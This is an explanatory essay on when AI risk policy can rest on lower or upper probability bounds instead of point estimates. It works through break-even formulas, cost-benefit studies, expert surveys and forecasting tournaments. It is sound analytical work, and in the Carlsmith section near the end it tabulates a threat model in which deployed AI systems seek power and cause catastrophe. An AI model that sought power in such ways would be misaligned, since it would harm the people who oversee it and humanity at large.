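# When can AI risk policy be justified by bounding arguments instead of point estimates?

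## What a bounding argument is

A bounding argument is an argument that a decision is right for every probability above, or every probability below, a stated value, so people can accept it without agreeing on the exact probability. A homeowner reasons this way when buying fire insurance without knowing the exact chance of a fire. Both sides in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) use bounding arguments. Advocates of precaution argue that a safeguard would be worth its cost even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were only 1%. Developers argue that they may release a product because its risk is at most some small figure.

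People have argued for a pause on advanced AI development both from an estimate and from a bound. The pause is part of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. According to Sanders's Senate office, the bill would halt advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses human cognition.

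In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, argued that it was time to pause because he put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, though he didn't claim precision. William Lawrence, then the Democratic nominee for a US House seat in Michigan, called for a pause without estimating the risk. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in September 2026 that Lawrence said he could not "see the future" but thought the risk too great if there was "even a 5% chance" that someone would release a bioweapon, that authoritarian rulers would use AI to tighten their grip, or that a rogue AI would cripple the economy by hacking.

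Suppose new evidence convinced both of them that the true chance was 10%. Irving would have to work out whether a pause is still worth having at a fifth of the original figure. Lawrence would have nothing to revise, because 10% is above 5%. (The two figures do not contradict each other, since one is for human extinction and the other for a list of lesser disasters.)

### Estimates, bounds and ranges

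In both of these arguments, a probability is a degree of belief. Nobody can calculate the frequency of AI catastrophes from past cases, so a figure like 50% measures how strongly a person expects the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that philosophers model such states of opinion with subjective probability functions. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance expects it as strongly as they would expect to draw the only black ball from an urn of 100. A point estimate is a single probability of this kind, offered as a best guess.

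The expected loss from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who is unsure how much to worry, reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is 0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion. The result is the same whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so Gowers needed no point estimate of the risk itself. The result does depend on the size of the reduction, and the 0.1 points is hypothetical.

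Now take the homeowner. The house would cost $300,000 to rebuild, and full cover costs $600 a year. At a yearly fire risk of 1 in 500 the expected loss is also $600, which makes 1 in 500 the break-even probability, the point at which the cover is worth just what it costs. The owner does not know the chance of a fire. But suppose the fire service's records for similar houses point to something between 1 in 400 and 1 in 100. The expected loss then lies between $750 and $3,000, and the cover is worth buying at every value in between. A neighbour who insists on 1 in 150 and another who insists on 1 in 300 can go on arguing without affecting the decision. (Most owners would pay somewhat more than the expected loss, because a fire would ruin them. That only lowers the probability at which they should buy.)

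In this example, 1 in 400 is a lower bound, a claim that the probability is at least that high, and 1 in 100 is an upper bound, a claim that it is no higher than that. The probability range is the set of values from one bound to the other, which the evidence does not rule out. If the insurer raises the premium to $1,500, the break-even probability becomes 1 in 200, which is inside the range. The owner then has to find out more about the house or decide on some other basis.

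Philosophers formalize the range as a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* likens a person's beliefs to a committee, with each function representing one member's opinions. For an event X, the lower envelope is the greatest lower bound of the members' probabilities, and the upper envelope is the least upper bound. If three members give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.5%, 2% and 8%, the envelopes are 0.5% and 8%. A looser bound, such as "at least 0.01%", is also true but may be too weak to decide anything. The homeowner who knows only that the risk is at least 1 in 1,000 can be sure only that the expected loss is at least $300, which does not justify a $600 premium. A bounding argument succeeds when every committee member would choose the same action based on their own probability.

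### Four statements that sound alike

People in the AI debate switch between four ways of talking about a small chance, often within a single paragraph, even though each commits them to something quite different.

| Statement | Claim about the probability p |
|---|---|
| "Even if it were 1%, we should act" | None; the claim is that 1% would be enough |
| "It is at least 1%" | p ≥ 1% |
| "It is at most 1%" | p ≤ 1% |
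| "We cannot rule it out" | p > 0 |

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, made an "even if" statement in 2025. Bengio said that events like extinction are so bad that "even if there was only a 1% chance" of one, it would be unacceptable, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. The 1% is a supposed bound, a value assumed for the sake of argument, so no forecast could confirm or refute the remark. The relevant evidence concerns costs and effects. The remark would gain support if people already pay gladly to avoid smaller chances of smaller losses, as the homeowner does. It would lose support if the only measures on offer cost more than removing a 1% chance of the harm is worth, or would not reduce the chance at all. A listener who puts the chance at one in a million can accept the whole remark and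 still oppose the policy. Persuading that listener requires the further claim that the chance is at least 1%.

That addition is an asserted lower bound, and it needs evidence about the world. Chappell (2026), in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, proposed that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance that artificial superintelligence arrives within five years. Richard Chappell, a philosopher, defended the figure by pointing to recent progress that surprised almost everyone and to the number of experts who take an early arrival seriously. One reader replied that any given decade has far less than a 1% chance, since there are so many possible decades, and that current language models lack abilities which general intelligence requires. The second claim can be tested, and continued progress in such models would weaken it. Another reader started from a 25%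 chance over the next century, spread it evenly to get 2.5% per decade, and cut that fivefold to be careful. This gave 0.5% for the coming decade, which is below Chappell's figure but which the reader still thought high enough to worry about. A sceptic in the same discussion objected that no outcome could settle the matter, because if ten years pass without superintelligence, the person who said 2% and the person who said 0.002% can both claim to have been right. The objection has force. Nobody can check a lower bound of this kind against a record, so it has to rest on reasons for expecting the event.

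Chappell also used the "even if" form. He argued that if there is "even a 1% chance" that people will develop, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive, that is a credible risk and warrants urgent research and precaution. This supposition and the asserted bound together make a complete argument, though its modest conclusion leaves open which precautions to take. But the 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance of a catastrophe. For someone who thinks its arrival would have a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the lower bound on catastrophe is 0.1%.

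The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). This is an upper bound on the risk, but it has no numerical value without an estimate of the chance of nuclear war. Evidence for an upper bound has to cover every route to the harm. Scientists come close to that for asteroids. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes how researchers extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out what size of impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. LeCun's claim has no comparable survey behind it. A critic could refute it by showing that a single route to AI catastrophe is as likely as nuclear war.

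"We cannot rule it out" is the weakest of the four. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building smarter-than-human AI, writes that it would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Taken literally, this is compatible with one chance in ten and with one in ten billion, and only a proof of impossibility would refute it. MIRI's case for alarm does not depend on this claim, since its researchers also expect a catastrophe if such AI arrives this decade. Others do argue from bare possibility. In a Senate speech in December 2026, Sanders granted that the experts' fears may be misplaced and then said "I would rather be safe than sorry", as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Without a lower bound above zero on the risk, this argument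 supports a pause on AI no better than it supports an equally costly defence against alien invasion.

### Why the form appeals in AI policy

Public figures differ widely in their p(doom), the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Axios lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called all such numbers a "wild guess". Organised forecasting exercises have not resolved the disagreement. But if a policy is worth adopting at any chance above 1%, these four people already agree on the premise that matters, and only people who may put the risk lower, such as LeCun, still need to be persuaded of it. A bound does not resolve differences in definition, however. Some people use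 "doom" for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, so people who agree that the chance of doom is above 1% may still be accepting different premises.

The estimates remain far apart partly because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Insurers price car cover using the accident records of similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of records might shift such an estimate by 20%. They find no comparable set of events for extinction by AI, and no theory that could replace one, as physics does for asteroids. They therefore regard estimates of this risk as guesses expressed as numbers. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, disputes this in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He splits the event into parts that have precedents: machines already outperform people in narrow domains,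 AI systems already pursue goals their designers did not intend, and more capable species have driven others extinct. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results. Sceptics can then contest specific estimates, but the errors multiply too. If each of three estimates could be out by a factor of five, their product could be out by a factor of 125. The method therefore suits a cautious lower bound better than a point estimate.

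Irving does not expect the basic disagreements about AI to be resolved until it is too late to change course. Tokson points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification before anyone could quantify the risks exactly. Bengio suggests in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that experts who disagree about probabilities can still agree that extinction would be bad enough to need special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". Under that proposal, the people who want to proceed would have to establish an upper bound on the probability of extinction.

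Narayanan and Kapoor distrust bounding arguments. They note that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk implies drastic measures such as stopping AI development, so an unjustified estimate of 1% does as much damage to policy as one of 10%. They want governments to adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". That advice is also a bounding argument, though an undemanding one, since a policy that helps on balance at zero risk needs no lower bound. One of their readers asked whether governments should also make sure their policies help if the risk is high.

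The usual case for a pause does not justify one if the risk is zero, so its supporters need a lower bound on the risk. But a lower bound is not enough. Even if Lawrence is right about the 5%, a pause might remove only a small part of the danger, do more harm than that reduction is worth, or give the lead to less careful developers. Better evidence for the 5% would not address any of these worries. What must be true, then, for the bound alone to settle the decision?

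## How a bound can settle a decision: the break-even calculation

A lower bound on a risk is enough to justify a policy if it is above the policy's break-even probability, and an upper bound is enough to reject the policy if it is below. The homeowner could find the break-even probability with one division because full insurance repays the whole loss. An AI policy would remove only part of the risk, so the calculation also needs the share of the risk that the policy removes, called the risk reduction.

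### The formula

Let p be the probability of the catastrophe without the policy, L the loss it would cause, C the policy's cost and r the risk reduction. Without the policy, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the probability falls to p × (1 − r), so the policy prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. Subtracting the cost gives the policy's net benefit:

net benefit = p × r × L − C

This is zero at the break-even probability, p*:

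p* = C / (r × L)

A policy that costs 2 units and removes 20% of the risk of losing 1,000 units has a break-even probability of 2 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 1%. Someone who is sure that the risk is at least 3% should support it, and so should someone who puts the risk at 40%. They disagree only about the size of the net benefit, which is 4 units at 3% and 78 units at 40%. Someone who is sure that the risk is at most 0.5% should oppose it.

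The bound works here because the net benefit rises steadily with p and so crosses zero only once. This requires that the policy cause no serious harm of its own, and that its cost and the share of the risk it removes stay the same whatever the risk is. That share may well change, because if AI is very dangerous, the reason may be that it is very hard to control, and modest safeguards would then do little. Suppose a testing rule costs 0.5 units and removes 10% of the risk if the risk is 1%, but only 0.01% of it if the risk is 50%. With a loss of 1,000 units, the rule prevents an expected loss of 1 unit if the risk is 1% and 0.05 units if it is 50%. The rule is worth its cost at 1% but not at 50%, so showing that the risk is at least 1% no longer justifies it.

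The formula can also give a break-even probability above 100%. If the policy that costs 2 units removed only 0.1% of the risk, its break-even probability would be 200%, so no evidence of danger could justify it.

In practice, people are unsure about all four quantities, so a careful bounding argument uses a cautious value for each. If the product of the lowest credible probability, risk reduction and loss still exceeds the highest credible cost, the policy is worth adopting. Failing this test is very weak evidence against a policy, because the four cautious values are unlikely to all be right.

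### Four policies and three thresholds

Governments usually have several policies to choose from. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 10,000 units and a government has four options, with costs and effects invented for illustration. The last three columns give each option's net benefit at three levels of risk.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | If risk is 0.1% | If risk is 1% | If risk is 5% |
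|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no action | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: testing and reporting duties | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| C: licensing | 10 | 30% | −7 | 20 | 140 |
| D: a long halt | 100 | 60% | −94 | −40 | 200 |

Testing is better than no action when the risk is above 0.5 / (0.1 × 10,000), or 0.05%. The choice between licensing and testing depends only on the differences between them. Licensing costs 9.5 units more and removes a further 20% of the risk, so it is better above 9.5 / (0.2 × 10,000), or 0.475%. A halt costs 90 units more than licensing and removes a further 30% of the risk, so it is better above 90 / (0.3 × 10,000), or 3%.

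A lower bound of 0.1% therefore rules out doing nothing, but does not show whether testing is enough. Raising it to 1% rules out stopping at testing and leaves the halt undecided. To settle on one policy, the government needs both a lower and an upper bound. If it knows that the risk lies between 0.5% and 2%, it should choose licensing, because licensing is the best of the four policies at every value in that range.

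Campaigners can go wrong by comparing their preferred policy only with doing nothing. Compared with no action, the halt breaks even at a risk of 100 / (0.6 × 10,000), or about 1.7%. At a risk of 2%, the halt has a net benefit of 20 units, but licensing has a net benefit of 50. Opponents of regulation can make a similar mistake by treating an argument against a halt as an argument against all regulation. Proof that the risk is at most 1% would show that a halt isn't justified, but it wouldn't weaken the case for testing.

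The thresholds also depend on how much each policy reduces the risk, which people dispute as much as the risk itself. If a halt removed 90% of the risk instead of 60%, it would beat licensing whenever the risk was above 1.5%. Two officials who agree that the risk is 2% could therefore still disagree about a halt if they expect it to remove different shares of that risk.

### Posner's implied probabilities

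Richard Posner, a US federal judge and legal scholar, ran this kind of calculation backwards in *Catastrophe* (2004). Posner's "inverse cost-benefit analysis" divides what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability at which that spending would make sense. If the true probability is clearly higher, Posner argued, the government is spending too little.

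Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* describes a talk in which Posner applied the method to a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans. Posner put the loss at $1 quadrillion: $7 million per life, plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which implies an annual probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the real probability was much higher, though he did not say by how much, and concluded that Americans were underspending.

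That conclusion does not follow from the division alone. Posner's figure, C / L, is the break-even probability only if the spending removes the whole risk. If the $2 billion removes a tenth of it, the break-even probability is 1 in 50,000. A true probability above break-even also shows only that the existing $2 billion is well spent. Whether to spend more depends on how much more risk the next billion would remove, just as the choice between testing and licensing depended on the difference between them.

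The magazine's own objection was that Posner had counted too little spending. Intelligence work, military action against terrorists and medical research all offer some protection against a biological attack. The writer guessed that including them would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. It is much harder to argue that the true probability is higher than that. With Posner's figure for the loss, that range corresponds to between $100 billion and $1 trillion of spending a year.

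The method works better for asteroids. According to Posner, astronomers put the annual chance of an impact that kills 1.5 billion people at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 50 million, while American spending implied a chance of 1 in 769 million. The astronomers' whole range is above the implied figure, so nobody has to choose a value from the range. Even at the bottom of the range, the existing spending is worthwhile if it removes at least 13% of the risk.

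*The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of the book, reports Posner's claim that such analysis is useful even when the probabilities are only wide bounds or slightly informed speculation. Parson, a law professor, agreed that each of Posner's four main risks deserved more attention, but thought this conclusion depended on separate arguments about each risk and very little on the general method. The asteroid case supports this view, since its strength comes from the astronomers' data. For abrupt climate change, Posner had no probability to compare with the implied probability. He set aside the risk of superintelligent machines because he thought they would become a real threat only after decades of scientific advance.

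### Break-even analysis in government

US regulators use break-even analysis when they cannot measure a rule's benefits. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) notes that even economists admit they do not yet know how to quantify some important benefits of regulation. Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and has measurable benefits of $150 million a year. Officials can then ask whether its unmeasured benefits are worth at least $50 million a year, which is easier than estimating their exact value.

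The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation for the president, recommends this approach in Circular A-4, its guide to regulatory analysis. OMB tells agencies to ask how small the unmeasured benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. This advice is in the 2003 version of the circular, which is in force again. OMB replaced that version in 2023, but President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing OMB to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 text (Federal Register, 2025). OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

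In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used the method to argue against the rise in US domestic security spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They concluded that the extra spending would be worth its cost only if the country would otherwise suffer 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square car bombing, or more than four a day.

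The figure comes from the break-even formula, with a yearly number of attacks in place of a probability. Mueller and Stewart wrote in Slate that the extra spending was $75 billion a year by 2009. According to their *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, that includes $15 billion for domestic intelligence and $10 billion for state and local security. Crikey's *How do you measure the effectiveness of spending intended to prevent terror* lists the other two inputs: a loss of $100 million per attack and a risk reduction of 45%, which it called very generous. Dividing $75 billion by 45% of $100 million gives 1,667 attacks a year.

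Mueller and Stewart did not need to estimate how many attacks to expect, because even with inputs that favoured the spending, any plausible upper bound on the number of attacks was far below 1,667. The weak point is the assumed loss of $100 million per attack. Crikey reported that, by the same formula, one attack like September 11 every year or a nuclear explosion in New York every 30 years would justify the spending. Someone who thinks that security spending mainly prevents rare disasters can reject the $100 million figure and accept the rest of the argument.

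Mueller and Stewart also found that the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees this work, had neglected two terms in the formula. They searched its documents extensively and found one numerical estimate of risk reduction and no figures for the likelihood of an attack, only words such as "high" and "imminent". When ranking targets to protect, the department often scored vulnerability and consequences together out of 80, scored likelihood out of 20, and added the two scores. A vital target that nobody would ever attack could therefore rank above a minor one that terrorists were certain to hit. Multiplying instead would have given the vital target an expected loss of zero.

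### What the calculation gives for AI

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued for government action almost entirely from bounds. They considered a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and valued it by the standard methods of US agencies, counting only benefits to Americans. They wrote that their risk estimates did not have to be accurate, because "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value".

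Shulman and Thornley defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and assumed that the package would lower the chance of one over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under nine billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such an event. The package would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They valued each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, which gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They assumed that the government pays at the start of the decade and gets the whole benefit at the end. They therefore discounted the benefit by 7% a year, the higher of the two rates that federal agencies must use. The discounted benefit is $646 billion, and the package costs less than $400 billion.

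On these figures, the package would break even if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. That is roughly a thirtieth of the total risk, which the paper puts at about 1.85% per decade. Someone who put the risk at 0.2% could still support the package, but only if they believed it would remove almost a third of that risk.

The assumption that most needs support is that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley asked readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claimed that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They called this a low bar and said they did not have space for a full defence. Their best guess was 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

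Only about $10 billion of the cost is for AI safety and governance, so we can infer little about AI from the result for the whole package. By the same method, that $10 billion would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A sceptic could accept that the spending would do this and still oppose anything as costly as a pause. Shulman and Thornley noted that a measure costing $1 trillion for the same 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk would be too expensive for the United States alone, though a group of countries could justify it by sharing the cost.

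In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) started from the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output (GDP) per head. Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

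In the main case, Jones assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones leaves out future generations. Spending can vary continuously, rather than in separate steps like the four policies above, and Jones looks for the level beyond which spending more is no longer worth the cost. In the March 2025 version, that level is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. It is 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if the starting risk is 2%, so the right amount depends heavily on a point estimate even if the case for spending something does not.

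To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In about a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or very hard to reduce.

These spending levels fail a direct break-even check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP. In Jones's main case, a life ten years from now is worth about 120 years of GDP per head, so lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about 0.4 years' GDP. The policy would cost about four times what its benefits are worth.

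The discrepancy comes from how the model treats time. Jones gives a simple test for whether to spend anything. Removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of a year's GDP, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of it, so that spending produces benefits worth about 30% of a year's GDP. Jones multiplies this by ten, for ten years of spending, and gets 3, well above the 1 needed to justify some spending. But ten years of spending also costs ten times as much. Including the full cost raises the break-even risk from about 0.33% to about 3.3%, so the assumed risk of 1% is no longer enough to justify any spending.

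That does not show that spending on AI safety is wasteful, because the result depends on how much the money reduces risk, and Jones had no data on that. Shulman and Thornley were far more optimistic. They expected their $400 billion package, about 1.4% of a year's US GDP, to reduce risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Under Jones's main assumptions, the same share of GDP would reduce it by about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. The comparison is rough, because most of the package deals with pandemics and nuclear war. Still, evidence about how much large spending on AI safety reduces risk would be more useful for judging whether it is worthwhile than another estimate of p(doom).

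### Mistaking the risk for the reduction

The value of a programme to reduce AI risk is the expected loss multiplied by the share of the risk it removes, but arguments about AI often leave out that share. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth $1 quadrillion and that AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending it. The expected loss is then $1 trillion, and a programme is worth that much only if it removes the whole risk. A programme that removes 5% of the risk is worth $50 billion, and one that removes 1% is worth $10 billion. For the 5% programme to justify a cost of $1 trillion, the chance of extinction would have to be 2%, twenty times the assumed figure.

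The mistake is easy to miss because a correct argument can use the same numbers. On these assumptions, a programme that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 trillion. The mistake is to treat a 0.1% risk of extinction as if it were a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in that risk.

Gowers avoided it, because the figure of eight million lives starts from a reduction in the risk. But Gowers wrote of reducing the probability "by 0.1%", which could mean either 0.1 percentage points or a thousandth of whatever risk there is. The figure of eight million is right only on the first reading. On the second, mathematicians would save about 800,000 lives in expectation if the risk is 10%, and about 80,000 if it is 1%.

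An argument that starts from the reduction in risk still needs a lower bound on the risk itself, because no programme can take 0.1 percentage points off a risk smaller than 0.1%. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 10,000 must therefore reject Gowers's figure of eight million, however effective they expect the mathematicians to be.

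## Whether a lower bound on AI risk can be defended

Showing that the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 1% requires reasons for rejecting every lower figure. An estimate of 5% does not provide them by itself, because whoever made it may also find 0.5% reasonable. Advocates of precaution have looked for support in surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments, arguments split into steps, and comparisons with past events.

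### Surveys of AI researchers

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers estimated how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 responses had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. Neither average is a lower bound, because about half of the researchers answered 5% or less and at least one in 20 answered 0%.

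The survey can support a lower bound less directly. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. (Tokson wrote that a majority did, which is true only at the top of that range.) Even if everyone else had answered zero, the average answer would be at least 3.8%. A minister who thinks the worried researchers have only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and that there is no risk if they are wrong, should still put the risk at 1% or more. To go lower, the minister would have to be over 90% sure that those researchers are mistaken.

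It is debatable how much to trust these survey estimates, partly because people choose whether to answer. The organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a nearly identical question beforehand and got a mean of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who attends such an event, and also to changes in the question and two years of AI progress. The results also depend on how researchers are questioned. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that existential threats were not a main concern when over 4,000 researchers were asked what worried them most. But a researcher can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something more likely.

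Close agreement among estimates would not establish a lower bound either, because the estimates may draw on the same sources. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, since the models plausibly average what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters. Human experts also read one another's figures, so their estimates may not be independent either.

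### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people to see whether those who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade one another. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly on short-term political and economic questions. As Hadshar describes, participants revised their forecasts over four stages, worked in teams, and competed for prizes for well-argued reasons. Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so for those questions the institute also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest, a method it calls reciprocal scoring.

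*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or cut the population below 5,000, by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, with quartiles of 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, their upper quartile was 1%, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the graph. A lower bound of 1% would therefore be higher than the forecasts of about three-quarters of the superforecasters and more than a quarter of the AI experts.

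The medians were much higher for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, at 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Someone who claims that the risk is "at least 1%" therefore has to specify which outcome they mean.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the concerned group and the sceptical group. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

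One group might deserve more trust if it was better at predicting other people's forecasts. The participants who were best at this gave lower extinction risks, with a median of 0.24% among the top AI experts and 0.088% among the top superforecasters. But there were only five such experts, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and may know each other's opinions well.

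The first results give no reason to prefer the lower figures. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. Across all 38 questions, forecasters' accuracy was not clearly related to their beliefs about long-term risk.

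The superforecasters' extinction figures also depended on how soon they expected powerful AI. In a follow-up survey, the median estimate among those who replied was 0.225% for extinction by 2100, but 1% if AI that can fully replace human labour arrives by 2070. Someone who has become more confident since 2022 that such AI will arrive by then should therefore move towards the higher figure, even if they share the superforecasters' other opinions.

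### What has changed since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years. The experts answered separately for two scenarios. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median forecasts.

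| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Despite four years of fast progress, the experts' long-run figures have not risen. Even in the rapid scenario, the 2026 experts gave no higher a risk for 2050 or 2100 than the 2022 experts gave overall. The figure for 2030 is higher in the rapid scenario, although less time remains. (The two panels had different members, so these differences may not reflect changes of mind.)

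The median expert sees at least a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 in both scenarios, so people who accept that expert's judgment can agree on a lower bound of 1% without settling how fast AI will progress. Combining the scenarios into one estimate would require a probability for each. An earlier result from the panel seemed to give rapid progress a 23% chance, but that number was a prediction of the share of panellists who would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute reworded its report after critics pointed this out.

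Lower bounds are much easier to defend for smaller harms. The median expert in 2026 gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Such outcomes included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Given these figures, Lawrence's 5% for harms such as a bioweapon or a hacker crippling the economy looks more secure than a claim about extinction. However, a policy's break-even probability is higher when the loss it addresses is smaller, so the lower bound must also be higher to justify the policy.

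### Multiplying the steps of an argument

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. The steps concern AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their own situation. Hadshar lists the first four probabilities and Carlsmith's overall figure of 5%, which implies a probability of about 37% that the last two steps both happen if the first four do.

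| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
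| The damage grows into an existential catastrophe (last two steps together) | 37% | 5% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities are best guesses, so their product is a best guess too. If each were a lower bound, the product would be a lower bound on the whole risk, because any other route to catastrophe could only add to it. Halving all six to be cautious would divide the product by 64, leaving less than 0.1%.

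Someone defending a lower bound of 1% would have to defend a minimum probability for each step. The product stays above 1% if every step is at least 77% as likely as Carlsmith thought, which means roughly 50% for the first step, 62% for the second and 31% for the third. Each of these claims is narrower than a claim about extinction, and evidence can bear on it. Progress since 2021 has made the first two easier to defend, and treating them as certain would raise the product from 5% to almost 10%. The third and the last two remain harder to test because they concern the behaviour of systems that do not exist yet.

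The number of steps can also affect the estimate. People often hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely, and ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%. A sceptic can therefore make a likely disaster look unlikely by splitting it into many steps, and an advocate can make an unlikely one look likely by leaving steps out.

### Comparing AI with past events

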